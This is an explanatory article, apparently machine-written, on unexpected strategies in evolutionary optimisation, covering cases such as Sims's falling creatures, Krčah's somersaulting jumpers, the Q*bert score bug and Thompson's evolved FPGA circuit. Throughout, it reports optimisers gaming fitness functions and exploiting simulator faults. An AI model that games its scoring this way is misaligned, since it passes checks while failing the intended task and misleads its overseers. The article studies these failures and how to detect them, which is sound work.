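# Unexpected strategies in evolutionary optimisation: cases, causes, risks and how they are found

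## How evolutionary optimisation works and what makes a strategy unexpected

Evolutionary optimisation is a way of designing things by computer, modelled on natural selection. An engineer starts with a batch of candidate designs, often random ones, scores them and makes altered copies of the better ones, then repeats the scoring and copying for many rounds. Engineers and scientists have used these procedures, called evolutionary algorithms, to design robot gaits, electronic circuits, lenses and computer programs. According to *The Basics*, a textbook chapter, John Holland introduced the best-known variety, the genetic algorithm, in the 1970s.

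These algorithms often produce strategies that their designers did not foresee. Some are real inventions, while others score highly but fail at the intended task.

Much of the appeal of evolutionary algorithms is that they need only some way of scoring a candidate, whereas backpropagation, the usual way of training a neural network, requires a clearly defined error function. Evolutionary algorithms can therefore work on problems where nobody can write down how a good solution differs from a bad one. However, once the designer has chosen how to encode the candidates, the designer can guide the search only through the score.

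### The evolutionary loop

Every candidate has two forms. The genotype is the encoded description that the algorithm copies and mutates, such as a string of numbers. The phenotype is the body, circuit or behaviour that this description produces. Eiben and Smith (2011), in *What is an EA*, describe it as the object in the original problem. The translation between the two matters because mutation acts on the genotype, while the score depends on the phenotype. *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) lists this translation as a separate component. In that paper, binary strings encode neural networks, and each network's score is its ability to learn. In many of the best-known cases, the evolved object is a controller, which is the program, network or circuit that decides what a system does.

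In each round, or generation, the algorithm decodes every genotype, runs the result and scores its measured performance using a rule called the fitness function. It then selects the parents. *The Basics* describes several selection methods. Truncation selection keeps the top fraction, while tournament selection draws a small group at random and takes its best member. Roulette-wheel selection gives every candidate a chance in proportion to its score, so candidate *i*, with score f(i), becomes a parent with probability f(i) / (f(1) + f(2) + … + f(n)).

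Variation comes next. Crossover combines the genotypes of two parents, for instance by cutting both at the same point and swapping the tails, and mutation then makes small random changes. The children replace some or all of the old population. Some versions carry the best few candidates over unchanged so that they are not lost by chance. The loop runs until a candidate reaches the required score or the designer stops it.

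Researchers have altered nearly every part of this scheme. Quality-diversity search keeps the best candidate found for each of many kinds of behaviour, whereas ordinary selection keeps only the best overall. MAP-Elites, the main example, divides the possible behaviours into a grid and stores the best candidate found for each cell. In language-model-guided evolution, a language model writes the variations, usually as edits to computer code.

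### One generation by hand

Suppose a designer wants a small two-legged robot to carry a parcel across a room while standing upright. The genotype consists of three numbers: how far the hips swing, how many steps the robot takes per second, and how far it leans forward. The fitness function is the distance, in metres, that the robot's torso travels in ten simulated seconds. All figures in this example are invented.

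| Controller | Hip swing (degrees) | Steps per second | Forward lean (degrees) | Score (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1.0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| B | 35 | 1.5 | 10 | 3.2 |
| C | 10 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| D | 30 | 0.5 | 20 | 1.4 |
| E, child of A and B | 20 | 1.5 | 12 | 2.6 |
| F, child of A and B | 35 | 1.2 | 5 | 3.9 |

The first generation consists of A to D. Truncation selection keeps the best two, A and B. (Roulette-wheel selection would have given C a 12 per cent chance at each draw, because it accounts for 0.9 of the total 7.5 metres.) Crossover cuts both parents after the first number and swaps what follows, which gives one child with the genotype 20, 1.5, 10 and another with 35, 1.0, 5. Mutation then changes the first child's lean from 10 to 12 degrees, producing E, and the second child's step rate from 1.0 to 1.2, producing F.

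The simulator scores both children, and they replace C and D. The population's average score has risen from about 1.9 metres to about 2.9, and the best score from 3.2 to 3.9. E scores lower than one of its parents, which is normal.

Selection uses only the last column of the table, so the algorithm has no record of why F travels farther than B. F may have a steadier gait, or it may stumble in a lucky direction.

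### The goal, the score and what produces the score

The intended goal is what the designer wants, in this case a parcel carried upright across a room. The fitness function measures only the distance travelled. The two agree as long as the robots move by walking upright, but nothing in the loop checks whether they still do. Eiben and Smith call the fitness function a heuristic estimate of a solution's quality, and like any estimate it can be wrong for solutions nobody has examined.

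The evaluator is everything used to produce a score: the fitness function, the simulator, the test data, the measuring instruments and any model that acts as a judge. In the example, the simulator calculates how the robot's feet grip the floor, and a mistake in that calculation changes the score just as a badly chosen fitness function does.

A solution evolved in simulation can perform worse in the physical world, a problem known as the reality gap. Some researchers avoid it through intrinsic evaluation, which scores each candidate on real hardware. The scores can then depend on quirks of the room and the instruments.

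Artificial evolution can run with or without a fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' own accounts of evolutionary surprises, likens selection by an explicit fitness function to horse breeding, where the breeder decides which animals reproduce. Systems without a fitness function are open-ended and closer to nature, with no target or assigned score. Programs that can copy themselves compete for a computer's memory and processing time, and those that survive and replicate leave descendants. Researchers mostly use such systems to study evolution itself.

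An experimenter who runs an open-ended system may still want to hold one trait steady while another evolves, for example, and may add a test that removes organisms that break this rule. The test then acts as an evaluator, and organisms can evolve that break the rule without being removed.

### When a strategy counts as unexpected

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether those came from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. Whether a strategy is unexpected therefore depends on the observer's expectations. A gait that surprises a newcomer may be familiar to someone who has run similar experiments for years. Lehman and colleagues report that seasoned researchers develop better intuitions but still encounter comical results in new simulations.

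An algorithm can surprise the person who wrote it, even though it is a list of unambiguous instructions. Lehman and colleagues explain this with a well-known result from theoretical computer science that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. This result shows that surprise is possible. They also claim that it is common, but they base that claim on the accounts themselves and say that they offer no formal proof.

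Lehman and colleagues also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable an event was once it has happened. Most of these strategies look obvious after someone has explained them. They ask readers to trust the experimenters' reports of their own surprise, which seems fair, but memory is then often the only evidence of what an experimenter expected. A prediction written down beforehand would be better evidence.

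Whether a strategy works doesn't depend on whether anyone expected it. Suppose the parcel robot's designer expects a score of about 5 metres, but three separate runs each end with a controller that scores 9 metres.

In one run, the forward lean evolves to 85 degrees. The robot topples at once, and its swinging hips roll it and the parcel across the floor. The simulator works correctly, and the fitness function measures what the designer specified. The strategy exploits a badly specified fitness function, which the designer can fix by counting distance only while the torso is upright.

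In another run the robot takes 40 steps per second. At that speed the simulator miscalculates the contact between foot and floor and pushes the robot forward. The robot is exploiting a fault in the evaluator's simulator, so the repair is to fix the simulator rather than rewrite the fitness function.

The last controller leans the other way and walks backwards, staying upright and keeping the parcel steady. This is a valid surprise, an unforeseen strategy that achieves the intended goal, so it needs no repair.

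An exploit is a strategy that scores well through a flaw or omission in the evaluator but fails the intended goal. All three robots score 9 metres, so the score doesn't distinguish the exploits from the invention. Telling them apart requires a behavioural audit, an examination of what a candidate does and how, separate from its score. In this example, watching the robots for ten seconds would almost be enough.

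The line between the two sorts of exploit is less firm than the example makes it look. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) draw much the same line for machine learning in general, between flawed reward signals and insufficiently constrained environments. They concede that it is fuzzy because rewards and environments jointly specify the task. They sometimes classify a case by how it was fixed. In one case, game-playing agents left the area in which they had control of their units, and the researchers changed the environment's boundary rules. Dharna and colleagues write that the same behaviour would have been classified under flawed rewards if the researchers had penalised the agents instead. The distinction is still worth keeping because it shows which component needs fixing, but a count of cases on each side would not mean much.

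### Why an evolved controller needs no intention to deceive

Researchers who describe these cases often say that evolution cheats or that digital organisms play dead. These terms are convenient but can mislead, because deceiving someone in the ordinary sense requires some idea of what they believe and an aim of making that belief false. The rolling robot's genotype consists of three numbers, which cannot represent such an idea.

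A random mutation made the robot lean more, so it tipped over and travelled a little farther. Its score went up, and the algorithm made more copies of it. Further mutations did the same again. The designer wanted an upright robot, but that wish had no effect on any of these steps, which would have been the same if the designer had wanted a rolling robot. Lehman and colleagues make the general point that evolution lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity. Dharna and colleagues say something similar of agents that earned high scores in the dungeon game *NetHack* by killing monsters on the early levels without ever progressing. They write that the agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable".

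The same reasoning explains behaviour that looks more cunning. An organism can act one way under test and another way outside it because its ancestors happened to vary in how they responded to the test conditions, and those with the useful difference left more offspring. The fitness landscape determines how readily such variants arise and spread. It consists of the score assigned to each genotype and the genotypes that one mutation can reach from it.

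The argument assumes that mutation is blind. In language-model-guided evolution, the variation comes from a model trained on human text, including a lot about tests and how people get round them. Deciding whether anything like intention is involved there requires separate evidence.

### The two main collections

Before 2018, most of these stories spread by word of mouth. A researcher who got a strange result would usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish the version that worked, and journals had little room for something as subjective as surprise. Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts by sending a call to the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 accounts, representing the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the paper has several dozen authors. It first appeared online in 2018, and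 the journal *Artificial Life* published it in 2020.

They sorted the accounts into four categories. "Misspecified fitness functions" and "unintended debugging" contain mostly exploits, with those in the second category relying on unnoticed faults in software or hardware. "Exceeded experimenter expectations" contains the valid surprises. "Convergence with biology" covers outcomes that resemble something in nature, whether or not the strategy met its goal. Several of these come from open-ended systems with no fitness function.

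The categories also match the three kinds of strategy only roughly in other cases. The debugging category includes two robot arms that did reach their goals with a part disabled, and the misspecified fitness function category includes a physics model that let every atom occupy the same point. Classifying each case by what happened in it is safer than relying on its heading.

*AI Finds A Way*, the sequel, came out in August 2026. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune co-wrote both papers. The sequel's 26 accounts extend well beyond evolution. Many concern reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, which plays the same role as a fitness function. Others concern language models and automated science. Dharna and colleagues circulated their call for stories through their own networks and on social media, and wrote directly to researchers who they thought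 had one, some of whom had told it over drinks at a conference. Contributors received credit by name instead of co-authorship, which the organisers say had caused many difficulties the first time.

The 26 accounts fall into five overlapping groups: superhuman performance, flawed rewards, flawed environments, failures of large pretrained models, and scientific discovery. Dharna and colleagues wanted surprises that arose while researchers were working on something else, so, with one exception, they left out staged tests of whether a model will manipulate or coerce people.

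They count 16 of the accounts as new and take the other 10 from public papers, interviews and posts. They use "new" loosely, since the 16 include some well-known experiments, such as the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, for which a participant has now added a recollection. The call asked for surprises, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", so the collection, like its predecessor, is evidence that such strategies occur, but not of how often.

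## Simulated creatures and game players that exploited the simulation

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual animals made of rectangular blocks. Each genotype described a body and its controller, a small network that read joint angles and ground contact and set the force at every joint. Sims typically ran 50 to 100 generations with a population of 300, each time keeping the best fifth and replacing the rest with the survivors' offspring. Many of the resulting creatures swam, walked or jumped well. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows them on video and links to a blooper reel of creatures that had found "unexpected methods of cheating". The footage makes his cases easier to check than many others from the period, for which the experimenter's account is the main evidence.

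### Falling over instead of walking

Lehman and colleagues report that the fitness function for walking was a creature's average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped the creatures would evolve legs or a snake-like motion. Instead, they evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Some somersaulted as they fell, which kept them moving longer.

Creatures can score well by falling because a tall body starts the test with stored energy. In an invented example, a uniform pole ten metres tall tips over while its foot stays in place. Its centre moves five metres sideways, so over ten seconds it averages 0.5 metres per second without using any muscles. A pole twice as tall would score twice as much. Falling requires only height, which any mutation that lengthens a block can add, whereas walking requires several joints to push in the right order.

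The fitness function caused this problem because it counted speed from any source. The simulated fall was realistic, since real poles fall the same way. Sims kept the formula but, before scoring began, ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. By then a tall body had collapsed, so any distance it covered afterwards came from its own movement.

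Sims met similar problems in other experiments. When pairs of creatures competed for eight seconds to control a cube, some were very tall and won by toppling onto it, so he made those creatures settle before the contest too. In the swimming trials, he gave extra weight to speed in the final part of the test, so that one good push at the start would not be enough.

### Two ways to score a jump

Peter Krčah later built on Sims's work in a different simulator and bred creatures to jump as high as possible. His first fitness function was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This often worked as intended, producing creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. Occasionally, though, a run produced a tall tower that never moved but scored well because its centre of gravity was already high. A tower one metre tall with its centre of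 gravity halfway up scores 50 centimetres, more than three times what the small jumpers could reach.

Krčah then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that was closest to the ground at the start. A motionless tower now earned nothing, since its bottom block stayed where it was. The numbers from the new experiment showed some extremely tall creatures whose jumps had improved nearly tenfold.

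When he watched them, he saw that they were somersaulting instead of jumping. Each had a long thin pole for a body, with a few large blocks on top like a head. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, swinging the foot high into the air. The fitness function tracked the block that formed the foot.

Written out, the mistake is easy to see. Let hᵢ(t) be the height of block i at time t, and let k be the block that is lowest at the start. Krčah's second function was

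max over t of hₖ(t)

Sims had scored jumping in 1994 by the maximum height of the creature's lowest part, which most naturally means

max over t of [min over i of hᵢ(t)]

This version uses whichever block is lowest at each moment. The two formulas give about the same score for a creature that jumps and stays upright, but very different scores for the somersaulting pole, because its head is near the ground when its foot is at the top. Under Sims's measure, the pole would have scored only for whatever small gap opened beneath its whole body.

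Both of Krčah's failures came from the fitness function, and the fix for the first allowed the second. Lehman and colleagues do not mention any fault in the simulated physics, and the towers and poles can be explained without one. The tenfold score was a reason for suspicion, but an excellent jumper would have received the same score.

### How a simulator creates energy

Other creatures did exploit the simulated physics. A simulator calculates positions and velocities only at moments separated by a time step, Δt, and estimates what happens in between. The simplest rule, the explicit Euler method, assumes that velocity and acceleration keep their starting values for the whole step.

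Consider a limb that swings on a spring without friction. Its position is x, its velocity is v, and its acceleration is −ω²x, where ω is the frequency of the swing in radians per second. One Euler step gives

x_new = x + vΔt

v_new = v − ω²xΔt

The limb's energy, per unit of mass, is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). Putting the new values into this formula gives

E_new = ½[(v − ω²xΔt)² + ω²(x + vΔt)²]

Multiplying out the squares produces two cross terms, −2ω²xvΔt and +2ω²xvΔt, which cancel. The rest factorises:

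E_new = ½(v² + ω²x²)(1 + ω²Δt²) = (1 + ω²Δt²)E

A real frictionless spring would keep its energy constant, but the simulated one gains energy at every step. With a time step of one thousandth of a second, the gains are as follows:

| Swings per second | Energy multiplied by, each step | Energy multiplied by, after one second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00004 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 1.00099 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.00395 | 51 |

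The energy grows at a rate proportional to the square of the frequency. A limb that swings once a second gains 4 per cent more energy in that second, which a little friction or water resistance would hide. A limb that swings ten times a second has 51 times its original energy after one second. Halving the time step reduces this to about seven times.

According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims's simulator first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for ordinary motion. Some swimmers then evolved small body parts that twitched rapidly, and the accumulated error drove the swimmers through the water at unrealistic speeds. The parts' small size fits the formula, since a lighter part on the same spring swings faster. A swimming creature is more complicated than one limb on a spring, so the derivation explains why twitching helped but can't predict how fast the creatures went.

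In this case the fault was in the simulator. The fitness function rewarded swimming speed, which would have been a sensible measure if the simulated water had obeyed the laws of physics. The simulator that Sims described in print used a more accurate integration method, Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg, which estimates its own error and adapts the step length.

Creatures also exploited bugs in how the simulation handled collisions. When Sims evolved creatures to jump, some knocked the corners of two of their body parts together in a way that triggered an error and threw them into the air. Others evolved paddles and moved by hitting themselves with them, which worked because the simulated collisions did not conserve momentum properly. Sims warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find any leak of energy, even one caused by rounding errors. He called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a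 physics program, though perhaps not the most practical one.

Almost two decades later, *Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) replaced the rigid blocks with soft robots made of several materials. Lehman and colleagues describe how robots exploited the simulator during this work. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. Robots with only a few cells evolved. During the long steps, their bottom cells sank into the ground before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator then pushed them back out hard enough to make the robots vibrate and drift swiftly across the floor.

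A simplified calculation shows where the energy came from. A cell moving down at speed v can sink as far as vΔt into the ground during a time step Δt before the simulator detects the contact. If the ground then pushes back like a spring of stiffness k, being compressed by that distance gives it energy ½k(vΔt)². Real ground would have taken that energy from the cell's motion by slowing it as it sank, but the simulated ground applied no force until the step ended, so the cell gained the energy without first losing any speed. A time step four times as long allows sixteen times as much energy to be gained this way.

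The fault was again in the simulator, but this time a robot's body determined how accurately it was simulated. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and adjusted the rule that set the time step.

Other groups who followed Sims used different approximations. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, a survey by Taylor and Massey, lists several. Taylor and Massey's own creatures ran on MathEngine, a ready-made physics engine that kept joints together with a correction called Baumgarte stabilisation. Such corrections can add energy, much as the ground in Cheney's simulation did. Lipson and Pollack treated motion as a series of resting positions. Creatures simulated this way have no momentum, so they gain nothing by twitching, but they also cannot run or jump. Lipson and Pollack later built real robots from their evolved crawlers.

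Evolution can also exploit bugs in an established engine. In the video game *NERO*, released in 2005, players train robots whose controllers evolve during play, and can put up walls to teach the robots to go round obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them climb straight over the walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial engine on which the game ran. The reward for getting past a wall was sound, and once the developers fixed the bug, the robots learned to walk round.

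### Numbers and boards too large to store

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for the equipment that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums as the cable runs out. A good controller stops the aircraft quickly without straining the aircraft, the hook, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it almost immediately produced nearly perfect controllers that could stop even heavy bombers.

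Feldt found no bugs in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. A computer stores each number in a fixed amount of space, and a number too large for that space can wrap round, as a car's odometer does. In a 16-bit whole number, the largest value is 65,535, and adding one gives zero. The evolved controllers braked so violently that the calculated force on the hook overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Since the score rewarded low stress, zero force received a perfect score, even though the same controller would have torn something apart on a real carrier.

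Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow. However, an overflow in standard floating-point arithmetic gives infinity, and wrapping to zero is typical of whole numbers, so the exact mechanism is a little unclear. The fault was in the simulator either way, and Feldt co-authored the paper. Low stress was reasonable to reward, provided that the stress figure was right.

The failure gave Feldt the idea of using evolutionary algorithms to find inputs that break a program. The tester rewards candidates for making the software behave unusually. Feldt also proposed using evolution to help engineers refine their requirements, since a ridiculous solution with a high score points to a requirement that nobody wrote down. Lehman and colleagues say that others later recognised this as important early work in search-based software engineering, which applies search algorithms to the design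 and testing of programs.

A student tournament in the same year produced another storage failure. Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class in artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinitely large board. Most students submitted conventional search programs. One submitted an evolved neural network whose output units used an exponential function to select squares across a very wide range of coordinates. A signal of 20 inside such a unit becomes e²⁰, or about 485 million.

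The network evolved to open with an extremely distant move, which won it many games. Its opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. A square board 485 million squares wide, for example, has more than 200 quadrillion squares to store.

The flaw was in the opposing programs, which were part of the evaluator because the network's score depended on how they responded. Neither the fitness function nor a physics simulator was broken. Whether this was an exploit is debatable, because the move was legal and a program that can't handle a legal move should arguably lose. But if the aim was to evolve a good player, the network had not become one, and it would presumably have struggled against any opponent that stored only the occupied squares.

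### Two tricks in *Q\*bert*

Commercial games have had far more testing than a student's program or a laboratory's simulator, but Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) found a new bug in one by accident. In *Back to Basics*, they were testing whether a very simple evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s could match a newer, more specialised one at eight Atari games. The bug was in *Q\*bert*, an old game in which a small orange character hops between platforms while enemies chase it.

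The algorithm, known as the canonical evolution strategy, keeps a single current neural network, in this case one with about 1.7 million parameters. The network receives the last four processed screen images and picks a joystick move. In each generation the algorithm makes 798 copies of the network, adds random noise to the parameters of each, and lets every copy play one game. It then ranks the copies by score and moves the current network towards a weighted average of the best 50. If θ stands for the current parameters, εᵢ for the noise in the copy ranked i, and σ for the size of the mutations, the update is

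θ_new = θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Each weight wᵢ is proportional to log(50.5) − log(i), and the weights add up to one. The best copy therefore gets about 8 per cent of the total weight and the fiftieth about 0.02 per cent. The weights depend only on rank, so a copy that scores a million points gets the same weight as any other copy ranked first.

In one of the two solutions, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits at the edge of the platforms until an enemy is right beside it, then jumps off. The enemy follows and dies, and the agent repeats this indefinitely. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent loses a life each time but earns enough points from the kill to win an extra life. This cycle was possible because they let each game continue after the first death, to allow strategies that span several lives.

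Lehman and colleagues instead say that a known bug stops the game from counting the jump as a lost life. Chrabaszcz and Hutter are among the co-authors of that paper, so the two explanations come from overlapping groups, and it is hard to say which is right. If the agent loses a life and earns it back, the game is working as written and the fault lies in using its points as the fitness function, but if the game fails to deduct the life, the fault lies in the game program, which serves as the simulator.

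The other solution is a clearer case of exploiting a bug in the game program. The agent completes the first level and then hops about, seemingly at random. The game doesn't move on to the next level. Instead, the platforms start to blink, and the agent rapidly gains points until the game reaches the researchers' time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why this happened. Lehman and colleagues report that it raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million, which made the counter roll over many times because it can only show 99,999. The original developers of *Q\*bert*, who had worked on a different version of the game, did not know about the bug either.

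The agent could not do this reliably. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks on *Q\*bert* and then tested each in 30 games, varying only the starting conditions. The three averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points, so only one of the three runs reached the huge scores. Even that network scored close to a million in only eight of its 30 games and far lower in the other 22, so its average is a poor guide to any single game. A fifth of the way through training, none of the three networks had averaged more than 8,000.

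Researchers use Atari scores to compare how well algorithms learn to play, and a million points from a stuck level with blinking platforms is useless for that comparison. The algorithm found a bug that players had missed for decades, but its strategies in other games were less surprising. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, most runs settled on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out, without learning to surface for air.

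### A game that a neural network imagined

Programmers wrote all the simulators described so far. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained neural networks to act as a simulator. They used a scenario from the shooting game *Doom* in which monsters across a room throw fireballs and the player can only dodge. The networks were trained on 10,000 games by a player that moved at random. One network learned to compress each screen image into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player was about to die, from the current numbers and the player's action. This second network could simulate an entire game by taking its own predictions as input.

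Ha and Schmidhuber then evolved a controller inside the imaginary game. It had only 1,088 parameters, and they optimised it with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns which parameters to vary together. Fitness was the number of time steps survived, up to a limit of 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved when a controller survives an average of more than 750 steps over 100 games.

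In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing during some games. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it. No move can do this in *Doom*. The network only approximated the game and couldn't even keep track of the number of monsters, so some sequences of moves led it to predict a room without fireballs.

Two features of the set-up made this easier. The training data came from random play, so deliberate movement could take the imaginary game into situations for which the network had few examples or none. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, gives this as the usual reason a controller that looks good in the model fails in the real game. The controller also received the second network's internal state as one of its inputs. Ha and Schmidhuber compare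 this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory, when players normally see only the screen.

To remedy this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the imaginary game less predictable. The second network assigns probabilities to a range of possible next moments, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice among them is. They evolved controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

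| Temperature | Average steps survived in the imaginary game | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moves at random survives for about 210 steps in the real game, so the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the network had so little randomness that it never switched to a future in which a monster fires. Any controller would have scored well there, so this is not really a case of clever exploitation. Putting out fireballs was different, because it depended on how the controller moved.

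At a temperature of 1.15, fireballs moved erratically and the controller sometimes died for no visible reason. The real game was easier for controllers that could cope with this, and they beat the best score on the public leaderboard at the time, 820. Their results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 556 steps. Raising the temperature to 1.30 lowered the average score but made the results more consistent.

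The fault was in the simulator, because survival time was a sound measure that rewarded dodging in the real game. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber suggest repeating a cycle in which the evolved controller plays the real game, the network is retrained on the recorded results, and the controller is evolved again. The network would then learn about the situations the controller actually reaches, including those where its earlier predictions were wrong.

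The imaginary scores fall at every step down the table, so a designer who trusted them would have picked a temperature of 0.10, the setting with the worst controller of the five. Ha and Schmidhuber could see that 1.15 was better because they could test the controllers in the real game.

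## Evolved circuits that used the physics around them

Intrinsic evaluation tests circuits on real hardware, so it avoids simulator errors. In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used it to evolve a circuit on a reconfigurable chip, and he could not fully explain how the circuit worked. Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, later tried to evolve an oscillator from transistors, but some of his circuits picked up radio signals instead. Both results became well known, and retellings often exaggerate how fragile Thompson's circuit was.

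### A tone discriminator without a clock

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip that a computer can quickly rewire. It holds a grid of small cells, and bits in the chip's memory set what each cell calculates and how it connects to its neighbours. Thompson used an early version of the Xilinx XC6216, which has 64 rows of 64 cells, and let evolution configure only a 10×10 corner. Each cell could compute any logical function of two inputs, or use one input to choose between two others. It could also pass signals straight through. Each cell took 18 bits to describe, so the genotype had 1,800 bits, and the number of possible genotypes has 542 digits. No setting could damage the chip, so the algorithm could try any of them.

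The task in Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) was to tell two tones apart. The input was a square wave, a signal that jumps between low and high, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. The output was supposed to be 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

A circuit with a clock could easily tell the tones apart by counting ticks between one jump of the input and the next. A resistor and a capacitor could also provide the timing, since a capacitor takes a predictable time to charge. Thompson provided neither a clock nor these components. A signal crosses one cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the slower tone repeats once a millisecond, at least 200,000 times longer. Many people thought that a hundred such cells could not distinguish the tones by themselves.

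The evolutionary algorithm was fairly conventional. It kept a population of 50 and copied the best genotype unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from parents chosen by rank, and the top-ranked genotype was expected to have twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. Crossover happened 70 per cent of the time, and each child received 2.7 mutations on average.

### A score that could register small improvements

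To score a circuit, the equipment fed it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An analogue integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. If iₜ is the integrator's reading for burst t, then, apart from a constant scaling factor,

fitness = | k₁ × (sum of iₜ over the five 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum of iₜ over the five 10 kHz bursts) |

The formula rewards a large difference between the average outputs for the two tones. The vertical bars discard the sign, so a circuit could go high for either tone. Thompson allowed both because he reasoned that a problem with more solutions is easier to solve.

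The experiment depended on the constants k₁ and k₂, which corrected for an error in the integrator. A circuit that simply connects its input to its output should score zero, because a square wave is high half the time at any frequency and so averages 2.5 volts for both tones. In practice the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. Thompson measured the effect and set k₁ to 1/30,730.746 and k₂ to 1/30,527.973, which brought a plain wire's score back to zero. The two constants differ by less than 0.7 per cent, but when he left both at 1, the tiny false difference made plain wires score better than anything else within reach, and the population stayed stuck on them. Thompson removed this exploit of the measuring instrument before the successful run.

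He had also tried recording only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a digital 0 from a digital 1, but those experiments failed. Suppose a mutation lowers the output from 5 volts to 4.8 during one of the tones. The integrator registers the 0.2-volt difference, so selection can favour the mutant, whereas a threshold gives it the same score as its parent. No circuit in the first random generation could do the task, so evolution had to start from differences of about this size.

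An oscilloscope, which draws voltage against time, stayed connected to the output throughout. It showed how the best circuit changed.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | A constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input, with a very fast ripple on the high parts |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
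| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct |

Between generations 1,400 and 2,800 the circuit swapped which tone produced the high output, a change the formula allowed. Thompson ran the algorithm to generation 5,000 and saw no further change.

Thompson wrote that the waveforms along the way would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". Each cell is a group of transistors that amplifies so strongly that its output normally ends up fully high or fully low, so designers treat it as a switch that is either on or off. In their designs, a clock gives every cell time to settle before its inputs change again. Thompson's cells had no clock and could form loops, so they could also behave as amplifiers, with intermediate voltages and uncoordinated timing.

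### Cells with no path to the output

The finished circuit had many interconnected feedback loops. Thompson first traced every route by which a signal could reach the output, then discarded the cells that were not on any of these routes, about half of the total.

Thompson then tested which of the hundred cells the circuit needed. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it by fixing its output at 0 or 1, and scored the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the cell clamped and tried another. It ran longer evaluations than the evolutionary algorithm had, to catch small losses. For some cells in one corner, clamping any one of them made no measurable difference, but clamping all of them did. To test these, he watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for occasional spikes.

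Only 32 cells mattered, and some of those had no connected path to the output. Clamping one of the unconnected cells in the top left corner produced stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Another cell, near the bottom right, was more important. Two active signals passed across it, and clamping the result of its own calculation severely impaired the circuit, even though that result was not sent to any other cell. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, where a changing voltage in one wire disturbs another nearby.

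Lehman and colleagues give a slightly different account, in which Thompson disabled the disconnected elements because he assumed they would have no effect. His own paper describes a systematic search for the cells that had an effect.

### What the circuit did with a pulse

Thompson and Layzell published a much fuller analysis of the circuit in 1999. They drew it as a logic diagram, provisionally treating every cell as an ordinary gate, and found three parts. Parts A and B contained loops, and part C was a loop that held the output steady.

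The output changed only when the input fell from high to low. The circuit also responded correctly to a single isolated pulse, although it had never been tested on one during evolution. A long pulse, like the high half of the 1 kHz wave, set the output low, and a short one set it high. The circuit was therefore measuring how long the input had stayed high, which is 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone and 50 for the faster one.

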